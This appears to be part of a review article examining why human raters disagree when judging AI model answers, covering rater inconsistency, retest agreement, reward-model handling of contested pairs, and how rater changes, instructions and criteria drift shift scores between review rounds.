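| Task | Underspecification | Which meaning of a vague request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
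| Refusals | Safety | Whether to decline because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | An answer that helps against one that declines | 5% | 4% |
| | Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors | How much a mistake or invented fact matters, or whether it is there | 14% | 24% |

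The columns add up to about 160 per cent because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause. When a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Individual raters disagree about how long an answer should be, although researchers often treat length as a bias that raters share because they favour longer answers on average.

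The shares depend on the prompts as well as the raters. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection designed to draw out harmful answers, which helps explain why disputes over refusals are common there and rare in HelpSteer2. A developer can't assume these percentages will hold for its own users.

The percentages are also rough. The researchers developed their categories on 100 contested pairs from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. These three agreed moderately on the full set of causes for a pair, with a kappa of about 0.6.

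They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. The method doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, which can't show whether a rater clicked carelessly. Almost any two answers differ in length or layout, so a reader looking for a reason can usually find one. Applying the same categories to pairs on which raters agreed would help. If those pairs differed in length just as often, the 38 per cent figure would be weak evidence of why people disagreed.

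### How reward models and judge models treat contested pairs

Whatever causes people to disagree about two responses, a model that predicts human preferences should predict a weaker preference between them when they do. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two predicted scores was smaller for sharply contested pairs than for pairs on which raters agreed. They used reward models built on Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, and two larger public reward models.

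AUROC here is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Every reward model that gave each answer a single score did worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.400 and 0.494. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority's choice did not help.

Even in theory, a single score per answer cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement, because two answers should score equally whether all raters find them equally good or half strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained models to predict a spread of scores for each answer. The best of these reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is a real improvement, but the model is still a weak detector of disagreement.

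A judge model also compared the answers. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1 per cent of pairs where raters agreed on one, 73.8 per cent of contested pairs, and 42.6 per cent of pairs that most raters had called a tie. So the judge could identify some ties, but it treated contested pairs much like those where raters agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in contested pairs (57.3 per cent) than in pairs where raters agreed (64.6 per cent), but not in those contested pairs where raters had strong opposite preferences (65.0 per cent).

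When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge also chose the complying answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. In a check of another test set, WildBench, the researchers found six vague requests where one model had asked the user to clarify, and that model's answer lost in five of them. Six cases are very few, but they suggest that a version that asks the café owner about the rent before giving an opinion could lose points.

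### Whether the same answers are always contentious

If some answers are simply hard to judge, a developer could identify them once and set them aside. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this idea on 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, each with two answers. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Two annotators judged each item in two ways at different times, by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two answers. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately did not define it.

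Agreement was similar in both formats. The two students had the same preference on 54 per cent of items when the researchers derived it from their separate scores for each answer, and on 59 per cent when the students chose directly, with weighted kappas of 0.38 and 0.40. This similarity is some evidence against the common belief that comparisons produce more consistent data. It doesn't weaken the case for having one rater judge both versions, because each derived preference also came from one student's scores for both answers, so that student's severity cancelled out there too.

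The items that divided the students were mostly different in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores differed by at least three points. By that definition, 9.8 per cent of the separate ratings and 13 per cent of the comparisons were ambiguous. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Unrelated sets of about this size would overlap by a little over 0.1.

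The researchers attribute this to the format, but their design cannot fully support that because nobody judged the items twice in the same format. With only two raters per item, a single hasty score can make an item look ambiguous. Raters also contradict themselves, so some of the ambiguous items would have changed on a second attempt anyway. Repeating the judgements in the same format would show how much of the change was due to the format.

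The study also found that the choice of annotator matters, but the alternative annotators were language models with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers derived the models' preferences from the probability each model assigned to each answer. The items on which two models disagreed had an overlap of less than 0.07 with those that divided the students. This is a reason not to use small models to predict which answers will divide people, but it does not show that different items would divide a different group of people.

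Even so, deleting contentious prompts after one review round may not produce high agreement in the next. Dropping the ambiguous items raised the students' weighted kappa for comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72, but an increase was almost certain because the researchers had removed the items with the largest disagreements.

### A case of near-perfect agreement

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports very different figures. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. Even the least similar pair reached 0.939. The intraclass correlation was 0.996.

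That last number describes the average of all nine raters, and averaging removes much of the individual variation. The Spearman-Brown formula links the reliability of one rater, r, to that of an average of k raters:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, a combined reliability of 0.996 for nine raters implies about 0.965 for one rater, which fits the average correlation. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55 for one person scoring interpretations of text. Nine raters with individual reliabilities of 0.5 would have a combined reliability of 0.90, so a panel's reliability can be high even when its members disagree considerably.

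Still, 0.965 for one rater is unusually high, probably in part because of the material. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and half of them were 77 characters or shorter. A fifth of the questions were about facts and another fifth about mathematics, and a short answer to a factual question is often clearly right or wrong.

A wider range of quality among the answers raises the intraclass correlation even if the raters are no more careful. Suppose each rater's scores scatter around an answer's true average with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 25 points, the intraclass correlation for one rater is 25² / (25² + 5²), or 0.96. If all the answers are competent and their true averages have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it falls to 0.50.

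If those same raters compare two answers whose true scores differ by 5 points, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each will prefer the better answer about 76 per cent of the time. Any two of them will agree about 64 per cent of the time. Raters can therefore be almost perfectly reliable across a wide range of answers and still show only the modest agreement that Bai and colleagues found on pairs.

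The material can't easily explain all of the agreement, though, because another fifth of the questions asked for writing, where tastes usually differ. Tiwari's intraclass correlation also counts differences in how harshly raters score as disagreement, so the nine raters must have used the 100-point scale in almost the same way, unlike the four raters in the product-design experiment.

A shared marking scheme, joint training or discussion could produce such uniformity, as discussion did among Stiennon's researchers. Tiwari describes the raters as independent but does not say how they were recruited or trained. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports those details, the result is better evidence that high agreement is possible on simple material than that a developer should expect it.

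### Error, unclear tasks or different values

Suppose two raters disagree about the replies to the café owner, and one prefers the warm reply. That rater may have made an error by missing the unrealistic profit forecast. Or they may have noticed it but, because the request was underspecified, assumed that the user had already decided to go ahead and wanted encouragement. Or they may have understood the situation just as the other rater did but have different values, and think an assistant shouldn't discourage an adult from pursuing a dream. The data would record the same choice in all three cases.

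There is good evidence that some disagreement is error. Bai and colleagues told crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, as one would expect if some of the raters' mistakes were independent. But leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model, so those raters' choices evidently still contained useful information.

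Liu and colleagues took preference pairs that their checks had rejected, swapped which answer was marked as preferred, and found that training on the swapped pairs improved their reward models. This is limited evidence of human error. Automatic methods had labelled nearly all the pairs in their collection, so people did not make most of the mistakes. The tests of the reward models also favoured clear, widely shared preferences, so reversing a legitimate minority view could raise the score just as correcting an error would.

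Their experiment with human annotators is more informative. The same people labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved a reward model's average test score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what the user probably wanted and how to judge that particular pair raised the gain to 1.1 points. Search engines and AI tools raised it to 3.2 points. Checking facts seems to have mattered more than clarifying the task, although about three-quarters of the pairs in the wider collection were objective. The 0.7-point gain from the notes is barely larger than the differences between the three sets before the experiment, which were up to 0.6 points.

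The case that unclear tasks cause disagreement is stronger for open-ended work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters agreed most on image generation, the only task with an external target for comparison, and less on the two open-ended tasks. Unclear tasks could also explain many of the style disputes that Zhang and colleagues recorded. If the user with the necklace question had asked for a one-line answer, most raters would presumably have rejected the 356-word reply. They may have disagreed about length because they made different guesses about what the user wanted.

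Disagreements about refusals are the most likely to reflect differing values. For example, two raters can interpret a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government the same way and still disagree about whether an assistant should help. Such cases are a small part of the published disagreement, except where researchers have chosen provocative prompts. Much of what the literature calls diverse human preferences concerns length and layout, which matter to users but are hardly conflicts of values.

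Simple experiments could separate these explanations. A developer could show raters a fact they had missed and ask them to judge again in private. If the disagreement came from error, most should change their minds. The developer could also add a sentence about the user's situation, without saying which answer to prefer, and see whether the raters converge. Detailed rules are a poor substitute for these experiments, because raters may follow a rule they disagree with. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines made labels more consistent but may have lost minority preferences.

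If neither the fact nor the context makes a difference, a developer can check whether each rater's choices form a pattern. MultiPref's raters judged about 225 pairs each, which should be enough to see whether someone who prefers a short answer to one prompt does so on others. A consistent pattern would be evidence against carelessness, but the rater could still be repeating the same mistake. For example, a rater who always trusts answers with links will look as consistent as one with a considered view about sources. A developer could tell them apart by showing both raters that the links are dead.

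## How far one rater disagrees with their own earlier ratings

Two raters who disagree about the replies to the café owner might each have chosen differently a week earlier. Retest agreement is how often a rater gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. The day's variation (D) and real changes of mind both lower it, and it limits how far raters can agree with anyone else.

### Why retest agreement sets a ceiling

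Suppose a rater would choose the blunt reply on 80 per cent of days and the warm one on 20 per cent, depending on their mood and what they notice. Their judgements on two different days would match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent. A second rater with the same probabilities would also agree with the first only 68 per cent of the time. In general, if raters' random errors are independent across occasions, the agreement rate between two people cannot exceed the average of their two retest rates.

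A reward model can predict a rater somewhat better than the rater's own earlier choice does, because it can always predict the likelier option. For a choice between two answers with retest agreement r, its highest possible accuracy is

(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

which is 80 per cent when r is 0.68.

When raters are inconsistent, the difference between two versions looks smaller than it is. If raters prefer the new version on 60 per cent of prompts but judge against their own preference a fifth of the time, the new version will win only 56 per cent of comparisons. Distinguishing 56 per cent from an even split takes nearly three times as many comparisons as distinguishing 60 per cent.

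*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) uses three terms from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff. Stability is a rater's agreement with themselves, reproducibility is agreement between raters, and accuracy is agreement with a standard. Low stability harms reproducibility and accuracy, though high stability doesn't guarantee either.

### Why most preference datasets cannot measure it

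In most preference datasets, raters rarely or never see the same item twice. Repeats cost money and add no new items, and Krippendorff warned that the extra time makes raters more careless and easily distracted. Raters may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

Amidei proposes a way to check a rater's consistency without having them rate anything twice. A rater who prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Someone choosing at random would pass this test 48 per cent of the time if ties are allowed and 75 per cent if they are not. Amidei considers the test unsuitable without ties because the higher pass rate leaves little room to separate careful raters from careless ones.

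The check also needs separate comparisons of at least three answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's raters ranked all the answers to a prompt together, so they could not have contradicted themselves in this way. The check can miss a change in a rater's standard from one day to the next, because the rater can pass it on both days.

### Repeats after three days and within one session

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a test of whether raters repeat their own judgements of recent assistants. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, but only one used stored personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

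| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60 to 84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41 to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57 to 78% |

The intervals treat the 75 judgements as independent, but only ten people made them, so the real uncertainty is greater. Strong preferences plausibly last better than slight ones, but the sample is too small to establish this. The other 32 per cent of cases were not necessarily reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to a tie counted as a failure to repeat the preference.

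Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs in which participants rated one answer "much better", out of 673 in which they preferred one answer to the other. This is reasonable for testing a predictor, but a developer comparing two similar versions may have mostly slight preferences to work with.

The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) at first seem much steadier. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of answers from 1 to 5, overall, in meaning and in form. Each person scored three of the pairs twice, and every repeated score was within one point of the original.

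This is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, because two scores chosen at random would meet it 52 per cent of the time. Raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The lowest of these rates, 67 per cent, is almost the same as the rate in the memory study.

The conditions also favoured consistency. Raters saw the repeats later in the same session, after at least 12 other items, so they had minutes, not days, to change their minds. They judged how similar two answers were rather than which was better. Qiu and colleagues swapped the left and right answers for the repeats, but a habit of favouring one side would not affect a similarity score.

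Raters can disagree with themselves within minutes when the rating format changes. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to four models, scored each conversation from 0 to 100, and ranked the models. Across 1,855 trials, the model with the highest score was also ranked first 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Tied scores may explain some of the mismatch.

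Two years earlier, the same people had described how an AI should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. People's general principles may be more stable than their judgements of particular answers, although it is easier to agree with your own earlier description than to come up with it again independently.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

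Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings often reflect no settled preference. They looked for near-repeats in two existing datasets: PRISM, the collection of slider ratings described earlier, and the data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points.

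| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from raters who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers, and it is not a contradiction to give different answers different scores.

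The PRISM median of 56.4 per cent is especially doubtful. It seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs in the paper's robustness checks. PRISM's participants held about six conversations each, too few for repeated questions to produce that many pairs. But up to four models answered each opening prompt, and pairing the answers within each of the 8,011 conversations would produce about 48,000 pairs. If the pool was built this way, the median mostly reflects people scoring different models' answers differently, as the study had asked them to.

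### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The better evidence is 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories, drawing on older research into opinions and choices. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time, and concluded that many had no real opinion, only a "non-attitude". The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one.

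| Category | Explanation offered | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | An answer that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
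| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater has a real view that is not yet firm | An answer agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

The percentages are shares of the large inconsistencies, not of all ratings. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that this gives no base rate. They also do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. If all 683 similar pairs had been exact repeats, the 44 would be 6 per cent of them. With fewer exact repeats, the share would be higher.

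The sorting method also influenced the result. To identify non-attitudes, the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the exchange. They decided that nobody could hold one about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. Few developers would judge a release by such exchanges. A rater's changing view of the reply to the café owner would probably count as a constructed preference, since the rater might notice its kindness one day and the missing warning another.

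Some of these inconsistencies may be between scores given at the same time. After the opening turn, participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* saw two answers from the same model together, and short answers can easily be identical. In one of the 44 cases, the same person scored a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" 100 and 50. That message comes from the middle of a conversation, so both copies of the reply were probably on the same screen, and the participant may have lowered one score just to mark a choice. A score of exactly 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper, which could also mean that participants left the slider in the middle.

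### How wording changes harm ratings

Three of the PluriHarms pairs contained what the researchers considered the same request worded in two ways. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5 per cent, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent.

In the reactor pair, one prompt asked how to override the boron controls in a nuclear reactor and ignore the alarms. The other asked how to maximise power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. The panel's average score was also lower for the second wording, at 64.7 compared with 79.6 for the first.

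The security pair consisted of two questions about how to find weaknesses in an app, one asked on behalf of a security researcher and the other by someone studying the subject. The average scores were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, but 22 per cent of raters changed their score by more than 30 points. The individual changes cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed them.

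Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these differences as constructed preferences. That seems reasonable for many of them, but the paired wordings are not perfectly equivalent. A request to maximise power output might sound like an engineer's question, and the first security prompt explicitly excludes exploiting the weaknesses. The pairs test whether raters respond to wording as well as to the underlying request, but not whether they would score an identical prompt the same way twice.

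### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the same size from that rater's scores

A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores varied less within a theme. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65.

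The ratio does not measure retest agreement, because the prompts within a theme differ. PluriHarms deliberately includes both milder and more severe requests, so a careful rater who distinguishes sharply between them will have high variance within the theme and may look inconsistent.

The ratio also doesn't fully account for the top of the scale. Dividing by the rater's own variance corrects for someone who uses a narrow range throughout. But suppose ten prompts deserve scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the five most harmful belong to one theme. A lenient rater gives those scores. A strict rater agrees on the order but adds 30 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100.

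| | Scores within the theme | Variance within the theme | Variance across all ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 250 | 917 | 0.27 |
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 20 | 521 | 0.04 |

Both raters are perfectly consistent, yet the lenient one has a ratio seven times as high. The bottom of the scale can have the opposite effect in mild themes, where lenient raters have less room to vary. Which effect is stronger depends on the scores, and the paper's appendix has no test of this, so the ceiling could account for part of the correlation. Repeating the analysis without scores near either end would be a first step in checking.

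The same ratio underlies the paper's most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the appendix, 17 labels changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen out of 150 prompts is 11.3 per cent. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, but the appendix does not explain it.

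Many flips were likely in any case, because Li and colleagues had chosen prompts of intermediate harm, for which a small change in the panel can reverse the majority label. The appendix does not report how many labels would change if half the raters were removed at random. The more consistent half was also much stricter, so keeping only those raters made the overall standard stricter. A developer who adopted this filter between two review rounds could see the violation rate rise even if the assistant had not changed.

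### Inattention and richer noise models

Raters may have been inconsistent because they were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies depend on wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, but they give no figures for those people. Raters are also probably most likely to click carelessly on greetings and thanks, so inattention could itself make inconsistency vary with content. The shift in the average score for the reactor prompts is harder to explain by inattention, since random clicking should affect both wordings alike.

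Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist and that someone who chooses an answer 75 per cent of the time may have a real but weak preference. They reply that the four categories need different remedies, and that a single noise term would not show which one to use. In their view, a developer should discard a non-attitude, ask a better question when raters construct their preferences, and repair a confusing task. This is a good argument if developers can tell the categories apart, but they cannot do so from a low retest rate alone. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to a bias towards leniency, but this depends on the doubtful correlation.

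### What it would cost to measure

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. Repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 bill.

Their suggestion that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably is optimistic. A rater who matched 14 of 20 earlier choices could have a true retest rate from about 48 to 85 per cent, too wide a range to justify dismissing the rater. Together, the 500 repeats would measure the panel's overall rate to within about 4 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if raters differ greatly. That would be enough for a developer to work out how many comparisons a release decision needs.

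## How scores shift from one review round to the next

Random inconsistency tends to average out across a large panel, but a shift that affects a whole review round does not. If version A's score comes from March and version B's from June, the gap between them includes the effect of everything else that changed in those three months.

### Feedback collected in batches from changing models

Training with human feedback usually runs in rounds, because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data. As the assistant improves, its answers become less like that data, so the developer has to collect new judgements on the latest version.

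Bai and colleagues first collected comparisons of answers from a single starting model. They then used a system that wrote several answers, most often 16, and kept the one their reward model scored highest. Finally they used RLHF-trained versions, which they replaced roughly every week for about five weeks. The group of crowd workers also changed during the project. The researchers think that the group's quality probably improved, but that experienced workers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations because the researchers discouraged repetition.

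Meta collected the preference data for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as it took on more raters. For Llama 3, Meta collected new preference data in each of six rounds and used its checks on the data to revise prompts and give raters feedback, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). These are sensible ways to train a model, but they make it hard to compare scores from early and late rounds.

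Bai and colleagues measured a set of models much like one that Anthropic had measured before. The new ratings, calculated from how often each model's answers won, were closer together than the old ones. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but noted that the crowd workers might also have changed, or might have come to expect more after working mostly with better models. The ratings alone gave no way to tell these explanations apart.

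### A change of raters

A new reviewer who gives lower scores can hide a real improvement in an assistant. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews against a nine-part rubric. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a second joined and took roughly half of each later batch. Within the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's.

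From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After adjusting for who had scored each interview, the researchers estimated a rise of 0.48. The raw average hid most of this improvement because the new reviewer scored more strictly. The first reviewer's scores alone also show a clear improvement. This is a good check because it needs no adjustment for strictness, but it would not reveal a gradual change in that reviewer's own standard.

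The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than the first on latency (how long the agent paused) but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation, so subtracting one number for strictness would not have corrected the scores. The second reviewer also reported critical failures in 2.0 per cent of interviews, against 5.0 per cent for the first. One new rater could therefore make a version's average score fall and its record on serious failures appear to improve. The direction of the bias depends on who joins or leaves, and one new rater has less effect on a larger panel.

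### Revised instructions

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the guidance for contractors who rate answers from Google's Gemini. Under the old guidance, as Android Authority summarises it, raters skipped a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. The new guidance required them to keep such prompts and "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor faced with a question about law.

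This kind of change would probably favour the later version when raters are checking for errors. Suppose experts find mistakes in 30 per cent of answers to specialist questions, and non-experts notice only a third of those mistakes. If non-experts take over half of these questions, the reported error rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent even though the assistant has not changed. When raters choose between two answers, guesses by non-experts move the result towards an even split and make a real difference look smaller. The press reports include no scores from before and after the change, so its effect on Gemini's ratings is unknown.

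Instructions can also change too often for a round to have a single standard. In September 2025 a Google rater told the Guardian that guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which draws on the same investigation, adds that many raters faced tight deadlines. These are workers' accounts rather than measurements. A developer could measure the effect cheaply by recording which version of the instructions each score was based on and having some raters score the same answers under both the old and new versions.

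### Criteria drift

People revise their criteria as they grade, even when the written instructions stay the same. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine developers use a tool that turns a person's grades into automatic checks to grade a language model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets.

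Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure whether to accept names taken from hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

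The two kinds of drift bias a comparison in opposite directions, because relaxing a criterion raises the scores of answers that raters see later, while adding one can lower them. If raters add a criterion after noticing a new fault in version B, they will count that fault against B but not against version A, which they have already scored. A rubric that a developer wrote around A's faults favours B instead, because B may have corrected those faults and introduced others that the rubric doesn't cover.

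One participant twice gave a failing grade to an output they did not think was bad, to match earlier grades. A rater who does this will look consistent in a retest even though their opinion has changed.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs in front of them, but the study is too short to show this. Some participants stopped after ten grades and others graded for up to ten minutes, so early changes could just be part of learning the task. Shankar and colleagues also did not measure how many grades would have changed under the final criteria, which a developer would need to judge how much the drift matters.

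Later work has found similar behaviour. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some users of an evaluation tool made their criteria more precise as they worked, while others made them more general. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), both subject experts and ordinary users changed their criteria after seeing outputs. That paper discusses whether this is real drift or a response to the particular outputs, and interprets the changes as people updating their beliefs on new evidence. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since either kind of change makes early and late scores incomparable. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) starts from the premise that people can't list their criteria in advance, and presents a tool, Attune, that derives scoring rules by comparing outputs with different scores.

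If looking at answers improves the criteria, raters can first revise the rubric on a trial set containing answers from both versions, then freeze it and score both versions from scratch. This is better than keeping a poor rubric just to make scores comparable.

### Different prompts and different rival answers

Meta asked the *Llama 2* raters to write relatively simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. The scores that its reward models gave to answers fell from batch to batch, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. The average length of an example, including the conversation before it, also rose from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words). Harder prompts put later versions at a disadvantage. Testing both versions on the same prompts removes this disadvantage, provided the developer has not trained the newer version on them.

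A version's win rate also depends on its opponent. Bai and colleagues used the standard Elo formula, in which a version with a rating lead of d points over its rival wins this share of comparisons:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If version A has a rating of 1000 and its rival is rated 900, A should win 64 per cent of the time. A better version B, rated 1050, should win only 50 per cent of the time if its rival in the next round is also rated 1050. A developer who compared the two win rates would conclude that B was worse.

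Judgements also get harder as the models being compared improve. In *Llama 2*, as the models improved, raters called one answer "significantly better" less often, and the share of comparisons where they marked the difference as negligible or were unsure rose sharply. A developer that discards near-ties, as Bai and colleagues did with their weakest preferences, will discard more from later rounds.

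### Experience and fatigue

Raters can get better or worse within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines data from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in sequence. They were right 94.9 per cent of the time, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably. One improved over the first images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose this worker as an example of drift, so the case does not show how common drift is. Image labels also have right answers, unlike many judgements about an assistant.

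If raters always score version B last, fatigue affects its scores more than the other version's. Tired raters might miss B's faults and score it too high, or become impatient and score it too low. Mixing the versions in random order turns most of this bias into random error.

Randomising the order of examples within a day can't remove a difference between days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasting phrases such as "rather than" in research papers, two annotators marked the examples they found annoying. One marked 5.6 per cent of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0 per cent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual fatigue does not explain the rise. The annotators labelled the second batch after the first had been analysed, which might have influenced them.

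The study included 80 hidden repeats per annotator. In these repeats, that annotator changed a label to "annoying" twice and never changed one away from it. Even if every repeated item had been labelled once on each of the two days, a real rise of 4.4 percentage points would have added only three or four "annoying" labels, so 80 repeats were too few to confirm or rule out a shift.

Researchers in educational testing have studied the same problem in exam markers. Zhang and Esposito cite Congdon and McQueen (2000) and Myford and Wolfe (2009) for the finding that raters differ in severity and that an individual rater's severity also drifts over time. It is therefore risky to train a panel once and assume that its standard will last.

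### Standards that rise as assistants improve

The largest study of a changing standard uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose either answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad, and see the models' names only afterwards. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

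For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1 per cent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a model with a 17 per cent rejection rate would have a rate of about 22 per cent three months later without getting any worse.

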